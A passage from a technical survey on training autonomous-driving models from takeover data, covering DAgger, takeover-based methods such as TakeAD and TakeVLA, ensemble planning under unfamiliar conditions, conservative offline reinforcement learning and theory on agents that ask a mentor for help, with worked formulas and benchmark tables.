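Khan and colleagues recommend further standard fields for the setting, such as junction type, traffic signals, weather and surrounding traffic. These would help engineers find comparable cases, but they wouldn't record how the driver responded.

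Companies could supply several of these fields without new equipment. Waymo already needed the sensor recordings, the software version and the paths that the car and other road users actually took to run its simulations. It also adds takeovers to a library of scenarios for testing later software. Publishing such recordings would raise privacy and commercial secrecy problems, but these are smaller for a company training its own system.

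The driver's reason is harder to collect, as it was for the pilots. To limit outcome bias, a company could ask its drivers to explain each takeover aloud within a few seconds, before they see any simulation of what would have happened without it. Even then, a driver who reacted by reflex may give a reason that only came to mind afterwards.

Waymo picks operators with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving and has them watch the road without having to steer. Schwall and colleagues therefore expect them to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers. That makes them good demonstrators, but a company that recorded its customers' takeovers could not assume they were as skilled.

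The moments when a driver chose not to intervene are the easiest to overlook, because nothing marks them in the recording. An engineer could search for scenes that resemble known takeovers but in which the driver's hands stayed off the wheel. Some of those drivers will have seen the danger and correctly trusted the car, and others will have missed it, so the engineer would also need to know where each driver was looking.

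## TakeAD and related experiments: training driving models on takeovers

Takeovers are attractive training data because they come from the situations a driving model handles badly. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models on them, mostly in simulators but in one case with takeovers from cars on public roads. A model trained by imitation can copy an expert almost perfectly from one moment to the next and still drive badly over a whole trip, and all of these groups were responding to that weakness.

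### How small errors grow

Suppose a model learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. A small steering error moves the car towards the edge, where the model has no examples to copy. Its next error is therefore likely to be larger, a problem called *compounding error*.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Divide the task into T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average rate at which the model departs from the expert's choice in situations that the expert visits. Then

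extra cost compared with the expert ≤ ε·T²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10, out of a maximum total cost of 100. The expected cost would be only 0.1 if each error affected a single step. In the worst case, all the errors come at the start and the model never recovers. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10 per cent chance of an error at the first step and none afterwards. That error can spoil all 100 steps, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the trip, the expected cost is about 5.

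Plain imitation can do better than this worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses models trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model heavily for giving the expert's action a very low probability. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of demonstrations such a model needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. But the model must be able to represent the expert's policy, and a model that relies on cameras cannot do so if the expert reacts to things the cameras miss.

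More recordings of good driving may not improve a driving model. Ross and colleagues trained a simple model to steer a kart in a racing game where the track floats in space and the kart can fall off at any point. Adding more laps by a human expert did not improve the model, because the laps were much alike and almost never showed how to recover from a mistake.

### Expert labels for the learner's own mistakes

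Their remedy was *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert choose the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier data, retrain the model and repeat.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off. Ross and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a model trained only on its play often got stuck against obstacles and had no example of how to get free. With DAgger, the model played until it got stuck, and was then trained on what the planner would do from there.

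The limit on the extra cost is now close to

u·ε·T

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To see where this comes from, imagine a trip that the expert drives from start to finish. On the next trip the model drives the first step and the expert drives the rest, then the model drives the first two steps, and so on. Each additional step adds at most u, and only when the model disagrees with the expert, which happens with average probability ε. By the time the model drives all T steps, the total is at most u·ε·T.

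With the same figures, this limit is 0.1u. If u were 3, meaning that an expert could always undo a wrong action with a penalty of no more than 3, the limit would be 0.3 instead of 10. The comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because ε now measures errors in the model's own situations, which may be harder to get right than the expert's.

The advantage disappears when mistakes cannot be undone. One wrong action can then spoil every remaining step, so u can be as large as T, and 0.1u is again 10. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives small examples of both cases. DAgger's extra cost grows as k·ε·T when the expert can recover in k steps, but every method can do as badly as ε·T² when recovery is impossible. For example, an expert's advice can't help once a car has gone over a cliff. Similarly, at the end of flight 232, changes in thrust could no longer take full effect before touchdown.

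DAgger is also awkward with human drivers, who cannot easily say how far they would turn the wheel while something else is steering. A takeover is a practical substitute. The model drives until the person intervenes, and the person's driving then supplies the examples. Simulators avoid the danger of letting a poor model drive, but *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025) points out that simulators must generate sensor images for wherever the model goes, which is resource-intensive.

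### Takeovers in a simulator

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines DAgger with a second kind of training that compares the expert's action with the model's. The expert is PDM-Lite, a program that drives by hand-written rules. It reads the exact positions and movements of everything around the car from CARLA, a driving simulator, while the model it teaches gets only images from six cameras.

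Liu and colleagues first trained the model by ordinary imitation. They then picked types of scenario in which the average driving score was below 60 out of 100 and let the model drive routes containing them. PDM-Lite ran alongside and took over for two seconds if either of two things happened:

- it predicted a collision
- its steering command differed from the model's by more than 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1

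The researchers threw out the few takeovers in which PDM-Lite itself crashed, left the route or got stuck. Each round produced about 5,800 to 8,600 samples.

The DAgger stage mixes the takeovers from all rounds with the original demonstrations and trains the model to match the expert's choices. The preference stage uses only the latest takeovers. In each one, it treats the expert's action, y₁, as better than the action the model currently considers most likely, y₂. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

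L = −log σ(β·log π(y₁) − β·log π(y₂) − γ) + log σ(−γ)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives to action y in that situation, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β and γ are constants, both set to 0.1. Suppose the model gives the expert's action a probability of 10 per cent and its most probable action 60 per cent. The loss is then about 0.10. If training moves these to 30 and 40 per cent, the loss falls to about 0.015. Once the expert's action is the model's most probable action, y₁ and y₂ are the same, the loss is zero, and that example no longer changes the model.

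Liu and colleagues argue that the two stages complement each other. Imitation makes the expert's action more likely but does not suppress the wrong one enough. The preference stage does suppress it, but works poorly if the model initially assigns very little probability to the right action.

TakeAD tested its model on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes covering 44 types of difficult interaction. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for violations. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes on time without violations. The middle rows of the table appear to describe a single round.

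| Training | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation only | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Plus DAgger | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Plus preferences | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Plus both | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| Plus both, four rounds | 71.39 | 40.83% |
| PDM-Lite, the expert | 96.25 | 83.49% |

The full method succeeded on about 34 more routes, too many to attribute to luck in the choice of routes. The evidence for combining the two stages is weaker. Using both gave only about four more successes than using preferences alone, and the results include no repeated training runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

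A simple rule raised the driving score more than the first round of takeover training did. Like many imitation-trained models, this one tended to remain stationary after stopping, so the researchers added a rule that presses the throttle for one second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with nothing in front of it. Before any takeover training, the rule raised the driving score from 56.28 to 61.82, but the share of successful routes hardly changed and the penalties for violations increased.

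Performance levelled off after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues blame the underlying model, which can detect a traffic light but not whether it is red. Training it on more takeovers therefore cannot teach it to respond to red lights.

### The seconds before a takeover

An expert usually takes over after the mistake has happened. A model that learns only from what the expert does next may become good at late rescues, when it would be better to avoid needing them.

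*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called TakeVLA. It builds on a model that writes a short sentence describing its next action, then produces a matching path and speed. PDM-Lite is again the expert, and it takes over for 2.5 seconds if the model fails to slow down behind another car, is within a second of hitting something, or gets stuck in heavy traffic.

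The expert was not driving in the second before the takeover, so the model has no expert actions to copy for that second. Gao and colleagues instead train the model to produce the right sentence for that moment. If the takeover prevented a collision, for example, the label is an instruction to stop now, with the reason. They rely on the model's existing link between words and driving to turn the earlier warning into earlier braking.

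They then add exploration. The system reconstructs two seconds of the scene, samples eight responses from the model, and scores each path by

R = −Σ 0.9^τ·(d_τ + 30·c_τ)

where τ counts steps of a fifth of a second, d_τ is the distance from the expert's path, and c_τ is 1 if the car overlaps another road user and 0 otherwise. Training makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

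Over three rounds, the Bench2Drive driving score rose from 84.79 to 89.72, and the share of successful routes rose from 64.84 to 73.73 per cent. *Time to collision* here is the average time the car would take to reach the road users ahead if they all kept their current speeds.

| Training in the first round | Driving score | Successful routes | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
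| Takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| Plus more urgent labels | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| Plus the second before | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| Plus exploration | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Nearly all of the first round's gain in successful routes came from the takeovers. The earlier warnings mainly increased the time to collision, as Gao and colleagues designed them to do, but a longer average time is only indirect evidence of fewer crashes.

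Human drivers also take over late, and they take over when they do not need to. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) trained a driving model on 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars recorded the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each takeover, including the sensor data, the model's planned paths and what the human did next. This is much of what California's reports leave out. Most of the takeovers involved navigation, lane changes or avoiding obstacles.

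To build better examples, Ren and colleagues shifted each human correction earlier by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. But a turn that was right at one point may take the car off the road if it is made two seconds earlier. They therefore added variations on the model's own plans and trained a second model to score all the candidates. It learned to give high scores to paths close to those the car took in normal automated driving or under human control after a takeover, and low scores to recorded paths that led to a takeover within six seconds. A candidate replaced the recorded path only in those six seconds, and only if it scored clearly higher. This happened about a third of the time.

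Ren and colleagues tested the model in reconstructions of real scenes that it had not trained on. Before the extra training, it passed 416 of 587 scenes. Training it to copy the recorded driving raised this to 442, and training it on the improved examples raised it to 479. When they let any higher-scoring candidate replace the recorded path during automated driving, the model did slightly worse, so leaving most of the record unchanged helped.

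This is the most relevant experiment here for anyone who wants to learn from human takeovers, because it used real people and had to deal with their mistakes. But the other traffic in the reconstructions followed its recorded path whatever the model did. The test could therefore show a collision that another driver would have braked to avoid, or miss one that another driver's bad reaction would have caused.

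### Sorting takeovers by cause

An engineer could also discard unnecessary takeovers before training. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by looking for unusual movement in the traffic. The system uses the driving model's training history to learn how other road users normally move. For each object near the car, it generates 1,000 predictions of where the object will be one second later. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01 per cent, the system marks that moment as the start of the takeover's cause. If it finds no such moment before the takeover, it treats the takeover as casual and ignores it.

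When there is a cause, the system turns the single recording into many training episodes. In some, the unusual behaviour happens as recorded, and simulated road users then react to what the model does. In others, the simulation takes over just before the unusual behaviour, so it probably doesn't happen. A model trained only on the first kind might learn to stop for every pedestrian near a kerb.

Zhou and colleagues recreated two types of real disengagement in CARLA, with 100 cases of each. They trained on at most about 5 per cent of the cases and tested on cases of the same type. The tests included milder versions in which the other person did nothing dangerous. A test could end in a pass, a collision or the car getting stuck.

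| Training method | Person rushes across: collisions | Person rushes across: passes | Car cuts in: collisions | Car cuts in: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recordings | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Variants from a random starting point | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| Variants from the identified cause | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

Starting each episode at a random point made the model too cautious. In the scenario with the person rushing across the road, collisions fell from 45 to 12 per cent, but the car got stuck in 39 per cent of tests. When the researchers started every episode at the moment of the takeover, the model hardly improved, because the mistake had usually already happened by then.

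The evidence for the filter itself is weaker. The researchers tested it on 2,400 frames of normal driving, which they treated as casual takeovers. It correctly found no cause in 92.5 per cent of them, and in 99.7 per cent when it considered only objects within 20 metres. Real casual takeovers probably happen more often when something looks slightly odd, which would make them harder to classify correctly.

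Even a very accurate filter would leave many unnecessary takeovers in a large collection. Waymo's 2020 study covered more than 27,000 disengagements and found 27 takeovers that prevented a collision. A filter that wrongly kept 0.3 per cent of the other disengagements would keep about 80. It would also throw out some useful cases. If the traffic behaves normally and the model makes a bad turn, the filter finds nothing unusual and discards the takeover as casual.

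### An expert that knows too much

PDM-Lite's privileged information helps it drive well, but can make its driving a poor example for a model that lacks that information. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out from behind one parked van in 50. PDM-Lite has the pedestrian's position, so it slows for that van and passes the other 49 at full speed. A model whose input shows only the vans can't tell them apart, and PDM-Lite's most common response to them is to keep going. A sensible driver who couldn't see behind the vans would slow down a little for every one, but PDM-Lite never demonstrates this.

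Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, rewrote PDM-Lite to drive more as if it had only the learner's sensors. The new expert, also called LEAD, ignores road users outside the learner's camera view. It slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning across a junction. It drives about as well as PDM-Lite, so any difference in how well the learner drives comes from how easy the expert is to copy.

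The researchers trained the same model on equal amounts of data from each expert. They then changed how the model receives its route, because PDM-Lite has the whole route, while the model had been given only a single point to aim for and sometimes steered straight at it through traffic. The table shows the effect of each change, averaged over three training runs, on Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2, a set of routes about 2 km long.

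| Model | Longest6 v2 driving score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Trained on LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Plus a redesign of how the model uses the point | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Plus three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Changing the expert added just over one point on Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long, but more than 11 on the longer routes. This would be expected if small misunderstandings compound. The driving score exaggerates the difference, because its penalties multiply and so weigh more on long routes. Even so, short tests can miss serious weaknesses. A rival model, HiP-AD, scores 86.8 on Bench2Drive but 7 on Longest6 v2, whereas PDM-Lite scores 97 and 73.

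With more data and better sensors, the new model scored 95 on Bench2Drive without takeover training. TakeVLA scored 89.72, but it uses only a front camera. Gao and colleagues suspect that their later rounds brought smaller gains because PDM-Lite has extra information. In TakeAD and TakeVLA, the expert may take over because of something the model could not have detected, and training then penalizes the model for missing it.

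Human drivers have different advantages. A test driver may hear a siren or make eye contact with a cyclist, and a car without the right sensors records neither. Nguyen and colleagues studied only a rule-based expert in simulation and leave open whether their approach works with human demonstrations. Applying it to human takeovers would at least require engineers to check whether the car's sensors picked up the cue that prompted the driver to act.

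### Emergencies outside the data

Takeover training clearly reduces recurring kinds of mistakes, but there is much less evidence that it prepares a model for an emergency unlike those in its training data. TakeAD's test routes differed from its training routes but contained many of the same types of scenario. Zhou and colleagues tested on the same two types of scenario they had trained on. Ren and colleagues tested on new takeovers from similar driving and left extremely rare cases to future work.

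Liu and colleagues also ran TakeAD, without further training, on a separate benchmark in which other vehicles hide a danger from view. This is the closest thing to a test of novelty. The average driving score rose from 68.17 before takeover training to 76.67 after it, so some of what the model learned carried over. But the dangers, such as sudden braking, left turns and drivers who run red lights, are familiar ones in a new setting.

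Nguyen and colleagues tested their best model on long routes in a simulated town called Town13. On a distance-adjusted version of the driving score, the model scored 14.65 when its training included the town and 4.04 when it did not. PDM-Lite scored 58.50. The model had no takeover training, so the result does not show how much takeovers would have helped, but it does show that a high score on familiar streets can greatly overstate how well a model drives elsewhere.

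These models also can't learn improvisation from PDM-Lite, because it only follows rules that its programmers wrote in advance. A model that copied it perfectly would have learned a procedure. Some of the human drivers in Ren and colleagues' recordings may have improvised, but the published results do not separate those cases from routine corrections.

TakeVLA's exploration could in principle find a better response than the expert's, but two things make this harder. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that this kind of training cannot improve behaviour that the model never produces, and a model is unlikely to produce a very unusual manoeuvre in eight attempts. The scoring also discourages departures from the expert's path. By the formula above, a safe path that stays 2 metres from the expert's for all ten steps after the start loses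 about 11.7 points, while a path that stays almost on the expert's but touches another car at the last step loses about 10.5. However, removing the distance term made the results slightly worse, so staying near the expert's path was useful in the test scenarios.

A stronger test would exclude one whole type of emergency, such as cars driving the wrong way, from all training. Researchers could then test the model on that type before and after takeover training. An improvement would be evidence of a more general skill. They should also count how often the car gets stuck, since a model that stops for anything strange might avoid collisions without having learned much.

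Giving the rarest takeovers more weight in training may hurt performance. In TakeVLA, the model performed best when about a fifth of its training examples came from takeovers. Performance declined steadily as that share rose, and was worst when the model trained on takeovers alone. If a fleet has only one recording of a particular emergency, repeating it many times may also teach the model incidental details of that event. DRARL's variants make better use of a single case, but they require a simulator that can predict how people would behave in it, which may be unknown for a truly new emergency.

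## Robust imitative planning and related methods: caution in unfamiliar situations

Takeover training prepares a driving model for emergencies in advance, but during one the model also needs to detect that its demonstrations no longer apply and have a safer alternative to following them. A single neural network is bad at detecting this because it tends to give confident answers even for inputs unlike anything in its training.

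A common remedy is an *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately for the same task. Their answers tend to differ in unfamiliar situations, because the training data push them towards similar answers only in familiar ones. The size of the difference can therefore serve as a warning that a situation is unfamiliar.

### Scoring a plan with several models

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble to choose how a car should drive. They called the method *robust imitative planning*:

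1. Engineers train several models, each on a different random sample of the same expert demonstrations.
2. For any plan y, meaning a path for the next few seconds, model k gives a score, log qₖ(y | x). The score is higher the more likely an expert would be to drive that path in scene x.
3. The planner searches for the path whose lowest score is as high as possible.

In symbols, the planner chooses

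y* = arg max over y of [ min over k of log qₖ(y | x) ]

If the car has a destination, the planner also favours paths that end near it. A milder version uses the average score instead of the lowest. In both versions, the variance of a plan's scores across the models measures how unfamiliar the situation is.

Suppose three models score two plans:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
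|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −2 | −3 | −3 | −2.67 | −3 | 0.22 |
| Unusual swerve | −0.5 | −0.5 | −5 | −2 | −5 | 4.5 |

Averaging the three models' scores selects the swerve, while using the worst score selects braking. Braking is right if model 3's low score for the swerve reflects a real danger that the other two models didn't learn. For example, its sample may have included more cyclists, and a cyclist may be riding where the car would swerve. The swerve is right if a fallen load is blocking the lane too close for the car to stop, and model 3 scores the swerve low only because its sample contained few swerves.

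As with any departure from a procedure, the decision to swerve also depends on the stakes. If there is a one-in-three chance that model 3's low score reflects a real danger, swerving is better as long as the gain from a safe swerve is more than half the harm from a dangerous one. But the scores can't be used to estimate these gains and harms, because they measure only how closely a plan resembles expert driving.

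The worst-case rule can also eliminate a good plan because a single badly trained model gives it a low score, and this becomes more likely as engineers add models. Filos and colleagues suggest a softer rule that uses a plan's lowest few scores instead of only the lowest.

### The CARNOVEL tests

Filos and colleagues trained their models on demonstrations by a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town, then tested them on CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar driving tasks they built in the CARLA simulator. They counted a run as a success if the car reached its destination without a crash or traffic violation.

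| Task | Runs | One model | Best score | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 40 | 70% | 75% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20% | 6% | 38% | 42% |
| Busy town | 110 | 47% | 51% | 65% | 63% |

The "best score" column shows results for an optimistic planner, which rates each plan by the highest score any model gives it. Averaging and the worst-case rule both beat this planner and the single model on every task, but neither was clearly better than the other. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using several models without relying on the most favourable one, and extreme pessimism seems to add little.

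Even the worst-case planner failed on 58 per cent of the roundabout runs, and these were fairly mild tests of novelty. The road layout was new, but ordinary careful driving still works on a roundabout, so the tests don't show how the planner would perform when every normal response is wrong.

To test the warning signal, the researchers collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the variance four seconds before the crash. The variance was a useful predictor, but a single model's score was not. The researchers proposed setting the alarm threshold to keep missed warnings at a chosen level. This does not control the number of false alarms, which is a serious gap when real emergencies are rare.

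In an adaptive version, the car requests a plan from an expert whenever the variance exceeds the threshold. It follows the plan, adds it to its data and immediately updates its models. This is close to DAgger, except that the car queries the expert only when uncertainty is high. On the tasks where the original planner did worst, success rose as the expert gave more demonstrations. However, the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which responds instantly and without fatigue. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs many examples and may lose old skills as it learns new ones.

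### Ensembles since 2025

Robust imitative planning is now mainly of historical interest, but newer driving systems still use its central idea. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it to diffusion models, which generate possible paths by gradually refining random noise. The system estimates its uncertainty from an ensemble of these paths and uses the estimate to drive more safely.

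*Mimir* (2025) points out that engineers have to train several models and then run them all in the car, which is one reason to change the design. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reduces the duplication by having several small output networks share one network that processes the input.

A more serious problem is that the models can agree and still be wrong. The ensemble in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) predicts what the car will observe next, so its models disagree when visible traffic behaves strangely. A vehicle hidden behind another may cause no disagreement, because every model predicts the same uneventful next moment when the visible scene is simple.

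The warning can also fail for technical reasons. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) studies a method that penalises a learner during training whenever an ensemble's variance exceeds a threshold set from expert data. When the learner and the ensemble used different types of probability distribution to represent actions, the variance often stayed below the threshold. The learner then received an almost uniformly positive reward, which gave it little guidance about when it had strayed. A threshold that works for one learner may therefore need to be tested again for another.

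### Pessimism about untried actions

The planners above learn what experts do. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns from fixed records that also contain rewards, which are numerical scores for how well things went. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards, then chooses the action with the highest estimate.

The records don't show how untried actions would have turned out. Suppose every driver in the records braked for a stopped lorry. The system's estimate of how well swerving would work is then little more than a guess, and if the guess is too high, the system will swerve. A system that could practise would try swerving and correct its estimate, but an offline system can learn only from the records.

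Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty that lowers the estimates for such actions. For one recorded step, a common version of the loss is

α·[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) ] + ½·(Q(s, a₀) − target)²

Here a₀ is the recorded action, and the target is the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next situation. α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all possible actions, so its logarithm is close to the highest estimate.

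Suppose braking is the recorded action, with an estimate of 5, and swerving is untried, with an estimate of 8. The expression in square brackets is then about 3.05. If training lowers the estimate for swerving to 2, the expression falls to about 0.05. The penalty lowers the estimate for swerving whether or not swerving is a bad idea.

In exchange, the system gets some protection against overconfidence. Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the learned policy's estimated value very likely will not exceed its true value. With more data, α can be smaller. On many standard tasks, the method earned two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods.

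### When rewards help more than imitation

If the records come from experts, an engineer could ignore the rewards and copy the experts' actions. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when copying is a worse choice than offline reinforcement learning. If the expert is perfect and the system starts from the same situations as the expert did, offline reinforcement learning has no general advantage. Both methods fail mainly in situations missing from the data.

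Offline reinforcement learning can do better under these conditions:

- **The starting situations change.** The system may then spend more time in situations that are rare in the records, where rewards help it to pick a good action.
- **Only a few moments are critical.** A robot can approach an object in many ways, but it must grip it correctly. Rewards can show that most approaches are good enough, so the system doesn't have to copy each one exactly.
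- **The data include mistakes, and the task is long.** Let H be the effective length of the task. With noisy data that still cover the important situations, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall from the best policy grows as √H, compared with H for imitation of an expert. If H goes from 100 to 10,000, √H grows tenfold and H a hundredfold.

The benefit of noisy data was large in simulated robot tasks. The table shows success rates for equal amounts of data.

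| Task | Imitation, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

The results in the middle column depend on careful tuning. Without it, conservative Q-learning scored 12 to 23 per cent on expert data, about the same as imitation or worse. With human demonstrations, its advantage nearly disappeared even after tuning. It scored 78 per cent to imitation's 71 on a hammering task, 79 to imitation's 86 on a door-opening task, and about the same as imitation on two others.

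These results support keeping failed improvisations in the training data, provided their outcomes are recorded. A collection of successful rescues gives a system no examples of what to avoid. But the condition about critical moments is less encouraging for emergencies, which can leave very few good actions, as when an aircraft is at 100 feet without flight controls. In the case Kumar and colleagues analysed, reinforcement learning gained its advantage at moments when many actions would work, and was no better than imitation at the critical ones.

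Newer work on ordinary driving strengthens the case. In *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025), conservative Q-learning succeeded 3.1 times as often as the best imitation model, with a collision rate 7.6 times lower. Its advantage came largely from recovering after errors.

Too much pessimism remains a problem. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that the penalty can make estimates too low, and that offline reinforcement learning suits large, flawed datasets better than the clean demonstrations robotics teams usually collect. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) reduce the excess pessimism by learning from several consecutive recorded steps at a time. They prove that the result can perform at least as well as the policy that produced the data. This minimum is useful for everyday tasks, but it helps little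 in an emergency where that policy would crash.

### The theory of asking for help

An agent that has never tried either of two actions cannot know which is disastrous. If it must learn alone and cannot undo a mistake, no method can guarantee a good result. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore give the agent a mentor who shows it what to do whenever it asks.

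The action at each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these chances over all T steps. An agent that is 99.99 per cent safe at each step therefore has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues define the agent's *regret*, R, as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

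Their key assumption, *local generalization*, is that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. If the mentor's advice was for situation x′, using it in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L·(distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. The agent works as follows:

1. It keeps a set of policies that the mentor might be following. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and gives more weight to the policies that match the answers.
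2. At each step, it picks an action from one of these policies.
3. It finds the most similar situation in which it has already asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor chose that same action.
4. If that situation is too different from the current one, or none exists, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

The first two steps keep mistakes rare, and the last two limit the harm each mistake does. If L is 0.1 and the agent reuses advice only within a distance of 0.01, a mistake adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk at that step.

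The main result is that the expected regret is at most a constant times

(d·L/σ)·T^(−1/(2n+1))·log T

Here n is the number of dimensions the agent needs to describe a situation, d measures how complicated the mentor's possible policies are, and σ is smaller when situations can cluster in a few places. As T grows, the bound falls towards zero, so over a long enough task the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. It does this by using a stricter standard of similarity for longer tasks.

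The agent also asks less often over time, but the decline can be extremely slow. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improved the limit on the number of questions and extended the theory to agents that must also earn rewards. The table shows the share of a million steps on which each version may have to ask, ignoring constants and other factors in the limits.

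| Dimensions | 2024 limit: T^(−1/(4n+2)) | 2025 limit: T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten dimensions, even the newer limit would not fall to 1 per cent until the task was 10⁴⁴ steps long. The safety bound also weakens. With ten dimensions and a million steps, its factor T^(−1/21)·log T is about 7. A probability cannot fall by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the other factors are small. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might do much better. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded demonstrations would greatly reduce the number of questions.

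Every algorithm needs some such restriction on the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues proved that without one, any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Learning the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another, so an agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the risks accumulate over a long task.

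The other assumptions are hard to meet in an emergency. The agent must see everything relevant and measure similarity perfectly. US Airways 1549 could glide to a runway from one position but not from where it was a few seconds later, so a good measure would have to treat these two nearly identical scenes as very different. The mentor must be available, which is doubtful if one person is helping many vehicles. The mentor must also know what to do, but the maintenance staff whom the crew of United 232 called for help had no answer.

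### When every familiar action fails

All these methods treat unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, and usually it is one. But if every familiar action leads to disaster, a cautious system will still choose one of them over an untried action that might be better. Suppose every familiar action in an emergency leads to a crash and has a value of −100, while an untried action has a true value of −20. If conservative Q-learning has pushed its estimate for the untried action down to −150, the system will choose a familiar one.

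Robust imitative planning has a similar weakness, because a plan that no expert has driven gets low scores from every model, even if it would work well. Filos and colleagues also tried a faster planner that could choose only from 64 typical expert paths. It did as well as the full search in familiar scenes but was of little use in unfamiliar ones.

A recent theoretical proposal makes the restriction explicit. The agent that Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe receives real rewards between 0 and 1 but considers it possible that a reward could be as low as −L. It hands control to a trusted mentor when the value it expects falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this, even if the agent otherwise expects perfect rewards:

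0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × (−999) = −1

If L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event of any given simple kind before a mentor has. This prevents new kinds of catastrophe if the mentors are safe, but it also means the agent could use an improvised technique only after a mentor had used it. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, and they suggest more adventurous mentors that engineers can formally verify to be safe. The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

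Another reply is to predict what an action will do instead of asking how familiar it is. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn how their surroundings change, describes planners that use an ensemble of such models. Each model predicts the result of an action, and the planner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ·u

Here u measures how much the predictions differ, and λ sets how cautious the planner is. Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of −100 with no uncertainty, while an untried one has a predicted reward of −40 and an uncertainty of 20. The untried action scores −60 when λ = 1, so the planner chooses it, but −120 when λ = 4, so the planner chooses the familiar one. The planner can now choose an action that no expert has demonstrated, but only if its designers have not set λ too high.

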